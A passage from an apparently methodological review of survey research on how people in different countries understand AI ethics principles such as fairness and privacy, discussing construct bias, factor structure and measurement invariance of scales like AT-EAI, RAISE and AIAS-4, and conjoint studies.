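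Nearly all of them also brought up a different remedy: reservations, the quotas that India's constitution allows for Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy), Adivasis (indigenous peoples) and other disadvantaged groups. Reservations set aside between 30% and 80% of places, depending on the policy. The US Supreme Court has banned various quotas. An American who wants AI to "treat all groups fairly" might therefore think a quota in a hiring system violates that principle, while an Indian activist who agrees with it just as strongly might think it requires a quota.

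These experts were committed to one side of an argument, and Sambasivan and colleagues did not set out to measure public opinion. It would be a mistake to call reservations the Indian idea of fairness, because they have provoked mass protests in India.

In *Public Perceptions of Fairness Metrics Across Borders* (2024), Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people each in China, France, Japan and the United States. They explained four mathematical standards of fairness and asked which was most appropriate for hiring, an employee award and a student art prize. The table applies the standards to an invented case in which 100 men and 50 women apply for a sales job, and 40 of the men and 10 of the women would sell well.

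| Standard | What must be equal for men and women | Example | Most often chosen in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative parity | Number hired | 15 men and 15 women | France |
| Demographic parity | Share of applicants hired | 20 of 100 men and 10 of 50 women | None of the four |
| Equal opportunity | Share of good sellers hired | 20 of 40 men and 5 of 10 women | Japan, United States |
| Equalized odds | The above, and share of weak sellers hired | Also 6 of 60 men and 4 of 40 women | China |

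Country predicted people's choices better than gender or religion did. Participants had read a definition of each standard, so bad translation of the word "fairness" probably doesn't explain the differences between countries. Participants seem to disagree about what fairness requires. A survey with a single question on how important fairness is would hide this disagreement, because someone in France who pictures equal numbers and someone in Japan who pictures equal chances for good candidates could both answer 6 out of 7.

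The French result has a serious problem. Sasaki and colleagues kept only participants who answered at least four of eight comprehension questions correctly, which left 512 people in China, 496 in Japan, 284 in the United States and 241 in France. The people who passed may not resemble those who failed, and the pass rate was twice as high in China as in France. Quantitative parity is also the easiest of the four standards to understand, and French participants rated all four about equally suitable, so some may have picked the simplest. But since 2000, French law has required parties to field equal numbers of men and women in many elections, which could make parity a familiar standard there.

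Economists have studied fairness in general with much larger samples. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with more than 65,000 people in 60 countries, and finds that countries differ mostly in whether people consider inequality caused by luck fair. Meritocrats accept inequality that results from merit but not from luck, egalitarians accept neither, and libertarians accept both. The meritocratic view is most common in the West, but the other two have substantial support in many countries. Participants weren't judging AI, but the same disagreement could easily extend to it. For example, a meritocrat might object to a lending model that scores applicants lower because of where they were born, while a libertarian might not.

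*Inequality acceptance in China*, from the Norwegian School of Economics, reports that people in China, like Americans, considered hard work and talent much fairer sources of inequality than luck. Chinese views were closer to American views than German views were. But Chinese support for redistribution by the government was much higher than American support and similar to German support. These results don't fit a simple contrast between East and West. Two populations can evidently share an idea of fairness and want different policies, so a researcher can't infer what people mean by "fairness" from the policies they favour.

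### Privacy

Surveys commonly treat privacy as control over one's own data, including who collects it, what they use it for, and whether they asked permission. The workshops of Hohendanner and colleagues suggest that this emphasis may depend partly on the society. Three of the five German groups raised privacy, as did one of the five Nigerian groups and none of the four Japanese ones. Groups in Germany and Nigeria asked for data protection, but only groups in Germany asked for rules on consent. This is weak evidence because there were only 14 groups, and people who did not mention privacy in a discussion about schools may still care about it.

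Defining privacy as individual control also assumes that each phone or account belongs to one person. Sambasivan and colleagues report that women in India often borrow phones, since men have better access to devices. The main threat to a woman's privacy may then be the relative who gets the phone back, and a company's consent form doesn't protect her from that relative. In an earlier study, published in 2018, Sambasivan and other researchers interviewed 199 women in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh and found that families expected to share women's phones and look through them. The women used app locks, deleted messages, switched to private modes or avoided some apps.

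The women's efforts to get privacy suggest that the sharing is not a sign that privacy matters less in these societies. They wanted privacy within relationships that they could not or did not want to leave. A scale made up of items about companies would have missed most of what they did to get it, so someone with a high need for privacy could score low.

The same household arrangements can also distort survey results. Some experts in India told Sambasivan and colleagues that heads of households, typically men, often answered door-to-door surveys on behalf of women, and that interviewers recorded the answers as the women's. A comparison of men's and women's concern for privacy would then include men's answers on both sides.

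A whole community can have an interest in its members' data. In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai, a Native American tribe in Arizona, gave blood for research on diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancient migrations, and the migration research conflicted with the tribe's account of its origins. The tribe sued, and Arizona State University settled in 2010 and returned the blood. Such findings affect every member, including people who never gave a sample, so individual consent covers only part of the complaint. The case also shows that a communal idea of privacy can exist within a country that researchers usually classify as individualist.

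### How much people share

Despite these differences, people in different societies share some views about fairness. Almås and colleagues found that across the world, the source of an inequality matters more to people than the cost of reducing it. Sambasivan and colleagues cite an experiment with children in seven societies, from Canada to Senegal. Children in all seven came to reject getting less than a peer, but they came to reject getting more than a peer in fewer of the societies.

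Official definitions overlap too. At a workshop of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations meeting, a panellist described AI fairness in India as equality, non-discrimination and inclusivity, and derived equality from the constitution (transcript in IGF's *Contextualising Fairness AI Governance in Asia*, 2024). Most of that would be familiar in Berlin or Chicago. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights has included a right to privacy since 1948, and India's Supreme Court unanimously held in 2017 that the country's constitution protects privacy, partly on grounds of individual autonomy.

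Defenders of universal rights add that people's claims don't depend on local opinion. A Dalit loan applicant is entitled to equal treatment even if everyone at the bank considers caste natural. This seems right as an argument about how developers should behave, but it doesn't make survey scores comparable. It does suggest that researchers could reduce this problem by choosing one definition, such as non-discrimination, and asking about that without using the word "fairness". They would then have to report the result as support for non-discrimination rather than for fairness in general.

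Another objection is that countries are the wrong units. *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden, 2022) studied how far people extend the same moral concern to strangers as to those close to them, and found large variation both within and across countries. *How Culture Shapes What People Want from AI* (Xu, Ge and colleagues) reports that Chinese respondents placed less importance on controlling AI, and more on connecting with it, than European Americans did. African American respondents resembled both groups. The result of comparing the United States as a whole with China would therefore have depended on the proportion of each American group in the sample.

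The word "fairness" may not be politically neutral even within one country. Jakesch and colleagues found that liberal-leaning Americans were more likely than conservatives to prioritise fairness in AI. People who reported experiences of discrimination were no more likely than others to do so. The survey defined a fair system as one that treats everyone equally and does not "reinforce biases or stereotypes". Conservatives may care less about fair AI, or they may have thought that this definition didn't match their own idea of fairness.

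People in the same country can mean different things by "fairness", which is a good reason to distrust both claims about national concepts and comparisons of national averages. If a third of a country's respondents think of quotas and the rest think of identical treatment, the country's average rating for "fairness" mixes support for two standards that can conflict.

### Finding the differences before the survey

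Construct bias can be invisible in the scores, so researchers have to look for it in other ways, preferably before they collect the data. The most direct method is cognitive interviewing. An interviewer gives a draft item to a few people in each country, often 10 to 30, and asks them to think aloud as they answer or to explain their answers afterwards, with questions such as "What did you picture when you read 'fair'?" or "Can you put the question in your own words?" If people in one country talk about quotas and people in another talk about accurate predictions, the item needs revision.

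In *A cross-cultural examination of ethical issues in AI development*, Eryilmaz (2026) used one questionnaire item to ask 127 people from 11 countries whether AI includes everyone, avoids bias and discrimination, and conforms to "social morals and ethics". Social morals differ between countries, so respondents who disagreed may have been judging AI by different standards, and it would have been worth asking them what they took "social morals" to mean. Five experts had reviewed the questionnaire, and its Cronbach's alpha was 0.98 after a pilot with 75 people, but a high alpha doesn't show how people interpreted the phrase.

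In four pilots with 320 crowdworkers in total, Jakesch and colleagues used ratings and open questions to test whether people understood the survey's explanations of each principle. They replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" and "beneficence" with "social good" because participants did not understand the originals well. They also wrote "human autonomy" in full, to avoid confusion with autonomous cars, and dropped "trust" because it overlapped with other values. These edits made the survey clearer but also changed its content. Safety is narrower than avoiding harm, since a system that works safely can still put people out of work.

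Cognitive interviews reveal which interpretations exist but not how common they are. Web probing measures this by adding an open question directly after the item in an online survey. Hundreds of people in each country explain their answers, and researchers count the interpretations. However, many people write only a few words, and no interviewer is there to ask what they meant. Coders also have to sort the explanations into categories, which brings back the problem that arose with "accessibility" in the workshops.

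Many researchers used to check translations by back-translation, in which a second translator turns the foreign version back into the original language and the researcher compares the result with the original. This can miss bad translations, because a second translator given a clumsy word-for-word rendering often guesses the original wording and produces perfect English. Large projects such as the European Social Survey now prefer team translation. Two translators work independently, then discuss each difference with a reviewer who knows survey design. One person makes the final decision on wording, and the team tests it on respondents and documents its decisions. The discussion can expose construct bias, because translators who can't agree on a word for "fairness" may have found that their language divides the concept differently.

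All of these methods begin with an existing item, usually written in English. Researchers in each country can find content that the first author never thought of by interviewing local people and writing their own items before seeing anyone else's. The teams then translate the combined set into every language and give all of it to respondents in every country. They can use the items that work in every country for comparison and separately report any that make sense in only one.

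Psychologists in Hong Kong and mainland China built a personality questionnaire from local sources in this way. It included a factor for harmony and give-and-take in relationships, which standard Western questionnaires largely lacked. Researchers later gave the questionnaire to European Americans and found a similar factor. An Indian team's items on quotas or shared phones might also measure something in Germany, but researchers will not learn this if every AI ethics survey starts from the same English list.

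## Questionnaires with several items per principle or attitude

With several items for each principle, a researcher can check whether people's answers separate the principles and whether the items work the same way in different groups. A single rating per principle cannot show either. The check for separation has to come first, because a claim that Germans care more about fairness than about responsibility means little if the questionnaire does not measure the two separately.

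### Whether the principles separate

Researchers in South Korea published the Attitudes Toward the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence scale (AT-EAI) in 2022. It covers fairness, transparency, non-maleficence, privacy and responsibility, the same five principles that Jobin and colleagues found in more than half of the guidelines. The researchers tested 42 items on 1,076 undergraduates and kept 17. Exploratory factor analysis, which groups items by how closely the answers correlate, produced five dimensions. These also fitted well in a confirmatory analysis, which tests a grouping chosen in advance. The results suggest that the five principles can be measured separately, but scale developers usually keep the items that fit neatly into one dimension, so the clear structure is partly due to how the items were selected.

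Ağaoğlu, Tarsuslu and colleagues (2025), in *Turkish adaptation of the artificial intelligence ethics scale (EAI)*, gave a translation to 656 nursing students at one university. The five dimensions largely reappeared, with Cronbach's alphas between 0.85 and 0.95. The study also checked discriminant validity directly. Each factor accounted for more than 50% of the variation in its own items and shared less than 31% of its variance with any other factor. The shared variance is the squared correlation, so no two factors correlated at more than about 0.56. A student's score on privacy would therefore predict only a little about the same student's score on transparency.

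The result was very different among engineers in Germany. In *Measuring attitudes toward responsible AI in engineering*, Mirsch, Knoth and colleagues (2026) built a scale called RAISE, starting from the AT-EAI. They wrote 54 items, cut them to 31 with help from two expert panels and a group of students, and collected answers from 235 engineering students and professionals. The five-factor model had a CFI of 0.661, far below the common minimum of 0.90, although its RMSEA of 0.068 was acceptable. Many items were only weakly related to their own factor.

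Mirsch and colleagues removed every item with a loading below 0.40, which left two of the eight fairness items, and refitted the model. Fairness now correlated at 0.954 with non-maleficence and at 0.985 with responsibility, so it shared 97% of its variance with responsibility. They therefore merged all three into a factor they called "do-no-harm". Further cuts left 15 items covering do-no-harm, transparency and privacy. This version had a CFI of 0.917, but they had revised the model using the same 235 people's answers, and they recommend testing it on a new sample.

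German engineers may still distinguish between fairness and responsibility. Two items are a weak basis for estimating a fairness factor. The wording may also have made the answers more similar, since three of the seven items in the final do-no-harm factor are about whether the engineer would do something "even if this increases" time and costs. An engineer who hates delays would score low on all three, whatever they think about the people affected.

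The merger also changed the content. None of the seven do-no-harm items mentions bias, discrimination or equal treatment, and the closest one is about considering all stakeholders' perspectives. A researcher who used the do-no-harm score to measure concern for fair AI would miss most of what the guidelines mean by fairness.

Bayram (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, arrived at four dimensions in Turkey. A ten-person focus group helped produce 46 items, which experts reduced to 12, three each on bias, transparency, accountability and data privacy. In a pilot with 120 health workers, a plot of the eigenvalues (which show how much variation each successive factor accounts for) was compatible with either three factors or four. The fourth factor's eigenvalue was 1.005, just above the usual cutoff of 1 for keeping a factor, so a different sample of 120 people could easily have produced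 three dimensions.

Bayram then surveyed 243 workers in the energy sector. The alphas for the four dimensions are 0.67, 0.74, 0.62 and 0.72. The alpha for all 12 items together is higher, at 0.84, partly because alpha rises with the number of items. If the items vary about equally, these alphas correspond to an average correlation of roughly 0.43 between items in the same dimension and 0.28 between items in different dimensions, so the dimensions are distinguishable, but not sharply.

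| Scale | Who answered | Dimensions kept | Evidence on whether they are distinct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT-EAI, South Korea | 1,076 undergraduates | 5 | Exploratory and confirmatory analyses both supported five |
| AT-EAI, Turkey | 656 nursing students | 5 | No correlation above about 0.56 |
| Bayram's scale, Turkey | 120 health workers, then 243 energy workers | 4 | Pilot plot compatible with three or four |
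| RAISE, Germany | 235 engineering students and professionals | 3 | Three of the original five correlated at 0.95 or more with fairness or were fairness itself |

Hartwig and colleagues (2022) gave people in Japan and the United States four dilemmas about AI, with 13 questions on ethical, legal and social issues, and combined the answers into an "ELSI score". They found that three questions, covering ethics, tradition and policies, could replace all 13. These questions differ from the three principles in RAISE, since a single question about ethics might cover fairness, privacy and harm at once. The short version is convenient, but one question per topic is too few to test for invariance between the two countries.

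The number of dimensions in a questionnaire is a poor guide to how many principles people distinguish, because it depends on which principles the developers set out to measure. None of the four questionnaires in the table has a factor for sustainability or dignity, for example, because none was designed to measure them. The number also depends on which items researchers keep and how strictly they decide whether to treat two factors as one.

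The correlations between factors are more useful. If fairness and responsibility correlate at 0.985, separate scores for them are nearly redundant, and any gap between the scores is mostly measurement error. With a correlation of 0.5, a country could plausibly score high on one and low on the other. If the same items produced a correlation of 0.5 in Turkey and 0.985 in Germany, configural invariance would be in serious doubt. The Turkish and German studies can't settle whether it holds, because they used different items and surveyed people in different professions.

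### What AI should do and what people think it does

Bayram's scale shares the names of its dimensions with other questionnaires, but its items instead measure whether people think well of AI as it is now. Respondents rate their agreement with the statements that AI systems do not make unfair decisions based on race, gender or other characteristics, for example, and that users' data are protected against unauthorised access and misuse. Someone who cares a great deal about discrimination and has read about biased hiring software would probably disagree with the first statement and get a low score.

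The privacy items in RAISE instead measure what engineers would insist on, such as using only AI systems that take privacy into account. An engineer who worries about privacy would score high on privacy in RAISE and low on privacy in Bayram's scale. Bayram accurately describes the scale as a measure of how people perceive AI ethics. But a reviewer who groups studies by label might put both under "attitudes to privacy" and conclude, without evidence, that Turkish workers care less about privacy than German engineers.

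One of the accountability items is the statement that mechanisms exist to hold people responsible for harmful uses of AI. Whether they do is partly a factual question about the law, so if people in two countries answer differently, both groups may be right about their own country.

### Factors that come from the wording

To stop people from getting a high score by agreeing with everything, developers often word some items so that agreement means a less favourable attitude. They flip the answers to those items before adding up the score. This is good practice, but the reversed wording can itself create factors.

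In the final version of RAISE, all three transparency items are reverse-worded (for example, that AI systems "do not have to explain" the reasoning behind their outcomes), and all seven do-no-harm items are worded positively. People who tend to agree with any statement would therefore score higher on do-no-harm and lower on transparency. This would weaken the correlation between the two factors and strengthen the correlations among the transparency items. Transparency may therefore look more distinct than it is, whereas fairness and responsibility merged, and their items had no such difference in wording by the end.

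*Measuring attitudes toward artificial intelligence*, by Li, Chong and colleagues (2026), shows how strongly the wording of items can affect how they group. They translated the ATTARI-12, a scale of general attitudes to AI, and gave it to 920 undergraduates at a Chinese university. Its 12 items are meant to cover three components of an attitude: what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they intend to behave. But the three factors correlated at more than 0.98. A two-factor model worked better, with all six positive items on one factor and all six reversed items on the other.

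Li and colleagues suggest that students group their views of AI into positive and negative emotions. This is possible because people can be excited and worried about AI at the same time, and the two factors correlated at only 0.47 in one half of the sample and 0.61 in the other. But students who agreed too readily, or who missed the word "not", would produce the same result. To separate these explanations, a questionnaire would need items that express worry without negation and items that express enthusiasm with it.

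Wording matters even more when researchers compare countries. If people in one country are more inclined to agree with statements in general, that tendency will raise the country's scores on principles with only positive items and lower them on principles with only reversed items. The country would seem to care more about preventing harm and less about transparency, even if neither were true.

### General attitudes across countries

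Researchers have tested invariance across countries for some short scales of general attitudes to AI, including the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4). Its four items, answered from 1 to 10, are that AI will improve my life, that it will improve my work, that I will use it in the future, and that it is positive for humanity. Talik, Talik and Grassini compared 511 people in Poland with 230 in the United Kingdom and 300 in the United States.

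| What the model holds equal | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Structure only | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| All loadings | 0.997 | 0.031 |
| All loadings except that of the humanity item | 1.000 | 0.007 |
| Intercepts as well | 0.975 | 0.067 |

Requiring equal loadings across the three countries lowered CFI by only 0.003 but raised RMSEA by more than the allowed 0.015, so Talik and colleagues let the humanity item's loading differ between countries. The test of equal intercepts then failed on both indices. They advise against comparing average attitudes across the three countries, and suggest that liking AI for oneself and thinking it good for humanity may be separate attitudes.

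The average answers suggest that a different item, future use, caused much of the problem with the intercepts. Americans scored higher than Poles by 0.45 points on life, 0.55 on work and 0.51 on humanity, but by 1.31 on future use. If the loadings are similar, a real difference in attitude should raise all four answers by similar amounts. Americans apparently expected to use AI more than their liking for it would predict, perhaps because their employers were already introducing it. Without the future-use item, the gap between the two countries shrinks from 0.71 to 0.50.

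The last step of the test may also have been too strict. A scalar model normally lets countries differ in their factor means, and for this scale it would then have at most 15 degrees of freedom. Talik and colleagues report 17, which suggests that their model also forced the three means to be equal. If so, a real difference in attitude would have counted as non-invariance, and the fall in CFI overstates the problem. The uneven gaps between items are still a reason for caution, and so are the differences between the samples. The Polish participants were about seven or eight years older on average, and the British and American data came from an earlier study.

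*Mapping AI learning readiness self-efficacy worldwide*, by Oksanen, Osma and colleagues, reports a larger test with a better result. Its questionnaire measures how confident people are that they can learn to use AI, and the test compared 13,796 people in 12 countries on six continents. The paper's total of 20,173 observations from 17 samples includes five additional Finnish surveys. CFI fell from 0.989 to 0.988 when loadings were required to be equal, and to 0.979 when intercepts were too. The second fall, 0.009, is just inside the usual limit of 0.01. Strict invariance failed, with a further fall of 0.021.

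This is much better evidence than most AI scales have, but it is weaker than it sounds. The model that required only the same factor structure across countries had an RMSEA of 0.109, above even the relaxed limit of 0.10 that Oksanen and colleagues adopted. In Brazil and France, fitted separately, RMSEA was about 0.16. Oksanen and colleagues could lower the high values by letting the first two items correlate beyond what the common factor explains, which suggests that a single factor doesn't fully describe the answers everywhere.

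Even with a perfect fit, national averages could differ because of modesty rather than confidence. All five items begin with "I'm confident in my ability to", and none is reversed. Total scores can range from 5 to 35, and the national averages ran from 19.3 in Japan to 28.7 in Brazil, or about 3.9 and 5.7 per item on a seven-point scale. Japanese respondents may be less confident, or they may consider it immodest to call themselves confident. Modesty would lower all five answers together, and the test for scalar invariance would not detect a uniform shift of that kind. The Brazilian sample was also more educated and better connected than the population, and no test of the items can correct for that.

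### Groups within one country

Items can also work differently for people who speak the same language. For *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Gender Differences Among Spanish Emerging Adults*, Gomez-Baya, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro (2026) gave the AIAS-4 to 407 students at ten universities in Andalusia. The structure and loadings were the same for women and men, but the intercepts were not. Men gave more favourable answers to every item, and the gap was largest for the belief that AI will improve one's life. Gomez-Baya and colleagues conclude that measurement bias may explain why women seemed more sceptical.

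Everyone in this survey read the same Spanish text, so a translation error is unlikely to explain why women and men answered the item differently. They may have pictured different things when they read about AI improving their lives. The item could also account for part of a gap between two countries if one national sample has more women than the other.

A different kind of failure can go unnoticed even when a scale meets the usual cut-off. Çelik Demirci, Besalti and Kul (2026), in *Psychometric validation of the Turkish Brief General AI Self-Efficacy Scale*, surveyed 941 trainee teachers with six items about using AI to handle problems. The scale easily passed the tests for invariance between women and men. The researchers then compared 700 people who reported little or no knowledge of AI with 176 who reported moderate knowledge. Requiring equal loadings in these two groups lowered CFI from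 0.977 to 0.968, a drop of 0.009, again just inside the limit of 0.01.

But when Çelik Demirci and colleagues looked at the loadings, those in the low-knowledge group were notably lower and some were negative. A negative loading means that people with more of the attribute agree *less* with the item, so including the item makes the total score a worse measure of the attribute. The configural model did not rule this out because it lets each group's loadings take any value. Çelik Demirci and colleagues treat the result as a limitation of the scale, which the change in CFI alone would not have revealed.

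They had left another 65 people, who claimed in-depth knowledge of AI, out of this comparison because 63% of them (about 41) had chosen the highest answer to all six items. The full sample, in which the scale had looked excellent, included these 41 or so people, and identical extreme answers make all the items correlate with one another. Judging by the reported averages and standard deviations, they alone would produce about half of the average correlation between the items (0.26 of 0.48). Much of the evidence for a single factor may therefore come from people who gave the same answer throughout without considering each item.

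Other tests by gender had better results. In Li and colleagues' Chinese study, requiring equal loadings and then equal intercepts for women and men lowered CFI by 0.002 each time. When the study compared science and technology students with humanities and social science students, requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by 0.005, but the chi-square test was significant (p = 0.021). Li and colleagues call this second result "partial" invariance, although their model kept all the intercepts equal and met their own limit for CFI. The term usually means something else, so readers have to check what each study did.

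The Turkish version of the AT-EAI is more relevant here than scales of one general attitude because it covers five principles. Ağaoğlu and colleagues report invariance between women and men at all levels, with changes in CFI below 0.01, so a scale with several principles can be invariant across groups. But this was an easy case, since the students attended the same university, were training for the same profession and spoke the same language.

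Mirsch and colleagues also say that RAISE has measurement invariance across demographic groups, but in their main text they support this by comparing average scores. They found no significant differences by gender, branch of engineering or employment after correcting for multiple tests. Similar averages are not evidence of invariance. If women cared more about privacy than men but chose lower numbers for the same level of concern, the two averages could match even though the scale was biased.

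### Why a general attitude is an easier case

A scale that measures liking for AI has a good chance of passing these tests because people can answer every item from their overall opinion of AI. An enthusiast can agree that AI will improve life and work without deciding what "fair" means. In Oksanen and colleagues' data, some correlations among the five items were between 0.77 and 0.88, so the items come close to being one question repeated five times. A translator would find it hard to change the meaning of one item without changing the others.

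A questionnaire on several principles must meet many more conditions than one on a single attitude before its scores can be compared across countries. For each pair of countries, the AIAS-4 needs three loadings and three intercepts to match, once the researcher has fixed the scale of the factor and allowed the means to differ. The AT-EAI, with 17 items on five factors, needs twelve loadings and twelve intercepts to match. The ten correlations between its factors can differ across countries, but none can be close to 1 in any country if the five scores are to measure different things.

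Local circumstances can affect each of those parameters separately. A data-protection law may change how people read an item about consent without affecting an item about explanations. The people whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed in India would think of quotas when reading an item about equal treatment, but probably not when reading one about data security. The one loading that Talik and colleagues had to free in the AIAS-4 belonged to the only item about society as a whole. Most items about principles are also about society as a whole.

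Principles are also hard to disagree with. The average scores in RAISE were between 3.90 and 4.10 out of 5, even after Mirsch and colleagues excluded 38 people who seemed to be giving socially desirable answers. When almost everyone agrees, answers vary little, which makes it hard to see which principles people endorse together. Items that mention a drawback of following the principle, as some in RAISE do, can help. But the drawback should vary from item to item, or the researcher may end up measuring how people feel about a single drawback, such as delays.

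For these reasons, showing that a general scale measures the same thing across groups does not show that questions about principles do. People can be confident about learning AI and still want strict rules on privacy, or dislike AI altogether and have no view on transparency. With the reservations above, the 12-country result supports comparing countries on confidence in learning AI, but not ranking them by concern for fairness.

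### What an adaptation in one country can show

Many studies translate an existing scale, test it in a new country and report that it is now ready for international comparison. Yamaguchi, Hashimoto and Saito (2025, *GAAIS-J*) did this for Japan with the 20-item General Attitudes toward Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), which covers positive and negative attitudes. In their analysis of answers from 3,689 people, the item "Organizations use AI unethically" had a loading of only 0.17. They dropped it, allowed a few pairs of items to share extra variation, and reached an acceptable CFI of 0.943.

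Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the item failed because Japanese people trust institutions more, so it measured cynicism about organisations as well as attitudes to AI. They may be right, but a survey in Japan alone cannot confirm this. The translation could have been awkward, or the item might also perform poorly in Britain if researchers used the same method there. Yamaguchi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a multi-group analysis. Removing the item also makes the questionnaire less useful for studying ethics, because that item asked most directly about unethical behaviour.

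An analysis of one country can show that the items form the expected factors there and that the scores are reliable. If studies in several countries find the same pattern, that is some evidence for configural invariance, but almost none about whether the intercepts are equal. If a translated word lowered everyone's answers to one item, as "appeal" did in the earlier example, a factor analysis of that country alone would still fit well, because it has no intercept from another country for comparison.

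The Polish AIAS-4 is a real example of the same problem. In Poland alone, the scale's fit and reliability were excellent, with a CFI of 1.00 and an alpha of 0.93. The problems with the humanity item's loading and the intercepts appeared only when Talik and colleagues analysed the Polish, British and American answers in one model.

Adaptations also become harder to compare when developers change the items. If a developer improves the fit in each country by dropping that country's weakest item, the resulting scales share a name but not all their items. The Japanese GAAIS now has 19 items. RAISE began from the AT-EAI, but it has new items and three dimensions instead of five, so researchers can't directly compare its scores with the Korean or Turkish ones.

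The Korean and Turkish versions of the AT-EAI are closer to each other, and researchers with both sets of answers could fit them in one model. New samples matched by subject and age would be better, because undergraduates in general and nursing students differ in more than nationality. Another research team may already have run this kind of test on a full set of principles. The studies of the AT-EAI, RAISE and Bayram's scale are not a substitute for it, because each had respondents from only one country, and even the AT-EAI covers only five of Jobin's eleven principles.

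## Surveys that ask one question per principle, and choice experiments

Surveys that cover a long list of principles tend to ask for one rating per principle or have people choose between hypothetical products, because four items for each of Jobin's eleven principles would already add up to 44.

With only one rating per principle, a researcher can't fit a factor model for each principle, and so can't tell real differences in concern from differences in translation or in how people use the scale.

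A researcher might try to get around this by treating the ratings of fairness, privacy and so on as items on one factor, "support for responsible AI". Suppose Germans care as much as Americans about AI ethics in general but less about fairness in particular. The fairness item would then have a lower intercept in Germany, but the same would happen if the German word for fairness were narrower. A failure of scalar invariance could therefore reflect either a real cultural difference or measurement error.

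### Ratings and picks from the same people

Jakesch and colleagues published their survey in 2022, before ChatGPT, so it is now mostly useful for its method. They compared a representative sample of 743 Americans with 755 crowdworkers and 175 people who worked on AI. After they removed everyone who failed more than one attention check, 516, 607 and 140 participants remained. Their list had 12 values, including "safety" and "social good", which had replaced harder terms in the pilots. Participants picked the five values they thought most important for AI. They also rated seven of the values, once each, for a system in a particular setting, such as a clinic or a bank, and said which value should take priority when two conflicted.

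The AI practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did, by about 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 after adjustment for demographics, but they were more likely to pick it as one of their top five values. These results are compatible because practitioners also rated most of the other values lower, so fairness could still rank near the top of a practitioner's own list with a modest rating. A survey with only one of these tasks would have been misleading about who cares more about fairness.

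The practitioners' lower ratings in general are harder to explain. One clue is how they rated "performance", meaning how well a system works. Performance is not one of Jobin's principles; Jakesch and colleagues added it because AI researchers value it. Practitioners rated it about 0.05 lower than the public did, nearly the same as the gap for fairness, though the performance gap was not statistically significant. Women rated both performance and fairness about 0.05 higher than men did. We would expect these patterns if the groups used the rating scale differently, but women may instead want more from AI in every respect.

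Ratings varied more by application than by group. People rated fairness 0.18 lower for a streaming service than for a bank, about three times the gap between practitioners and the public. If a survey asks about "AI" without naming an application, people in one country might picture loans while people in another picture film recommendations. Their ratings could then differ a lot even if they have the same values.

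### Concern depends on the application

A Japanese survey described in the University of Tokyo's *Measuring trust in AI* (2022) asked respondents to judge four uses of AI (art, customer service, autonomous weapons and crime prediction) on each of the eight themes that Fjeld and colleagues had found in guidelines. The researchers plotted the eight answers as an octagon and called the method "octagon measurement". Respondents were far more sceptical of autonomous weapons than of the other three uses. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* adds that attitudes were associated with age, while the effects of gender and of understanding AI depended on the theme and the scenario.

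The team hoped that the method could lead to a "universal scale" for comparing ethical issues around AI. The design could serve that goal because each theme has four answers, one per scenario, which a researcher could treat as four items in a factor model. If people have a stable attitude to privacy, their privacy answers should correlate across scenarios, even after the model accounts for how much they dislike each scenario overall. If the model finds only dislike of particular scenarios, such as weapons or crime prediction, the eight themes mostly measure whether people like the application.

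When the team extended the work to the United States and Germany, however, they replaced the eight themes with three questions proposed by Hartwig and colleagues, on ethical, legal and social issues. The University of Tokyo's *Researchers develop a new way to see how people feel* (2022) describes samples of about 1,000 people per country and four groups of respondents: optimistic, negative, concerned about the law, and unconcerned about it. This version can't be used to compare countries on privacy or fairness because it has no question about either.

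Which country was most concerned depended on the scenario. Japanese respondents worried more than the others about autonomous weapons. According to the announcement in Asia Research News, Germans and Americans worried more about the ethical and social side of the entertainment scenario, in which AI copied a dead singer's voice. The announcements differ on crime, with Asia Research News reporting more concern among the Japanese and Kanazawa University (2022) highlighting the concerns of Americans. Averaging the four scenarios would produce a ranking of countries that depended on how many scenarios involved weapons.

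### Choosing between imaginary systems

People tend to rate every principle highly when they rate each one separately. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021) avoided this in *AI-Ethics by Design* with a conjoint survey, in which people rate whole products and researchers estimate how much each feature contributed to the ratings. They showed German adults eight versions of an AI system for detecting tax fraud. Every version had a green tick or a red cross beside each of seven principles, and people rated how much they liked it from 1 to 7. The researchers then ran a regression for each person to estimate how many points each tick added.

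For the 1,099 people in the analysis, accountability added the most on average (0.80 points). Fairness, privacy and security added 0.66 each, accuracy 0.64 and explainability 0.57. Machine autonomy, which here meant that no human supervised the system, added the least, at 0.32. Jobin's heading "freedom and autonomy" is about human autonomy, so a reviewer who matched the two studies by the word "autonomy" would be comparing near-opposites.

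These similar averages combined five groups with quite different answers. The largest, 31% of the sample, gave one version an average of 6.3, apparently the one with every box ticked, and gave the other seven about 2. This group wanted all the principles together, rather than a bit more of each. It seemed to weigh them equally because the model adds up separate contributions, which turns this pattern into seven equal weights. Some people may also have just counted green ticks, including the one for having no human supervision.

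Another 24% were "indifferent", meaning the ticks barely affected their ratings. Kieslich and colleagues had already removed 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating, because their answers contained no preferences to analyse. Counting them as indifferent would raise the share to about 31%. It isn't clear how many of these people had no preference and how many weren't paying attention. The regression estimates seven weights and a baseline from each person's eight ratings, so it fits every individual perfectly and can't show who was answering at random.

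Carroll and colleagues asked 829 participants in the United States, China, Germany and Australia for choices instead of ratings. Each participant made 11 choices between AI systems for medical diagnosis, bank loans or education. Overall, privacy had the largest weight (0.23), followed by justice and fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16), while sustainability and solidarity had the smallest. Fairness had the largest weight for bank loans, and the weight of avoiding harm increased most in medicine.

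These weights are small. Based on the published fit statistics, the basic model gave the option people chose a typical probability of about 51%, compared with 50% by chance. The best model, which sorted people into four classes, reached about 53%. The largest class, with 47% of participants, had weights close to zero for everything except responsibility. Its responsibility weight of 0.10 would raise the chance of choosing a system from 50% to only about 52.5%.

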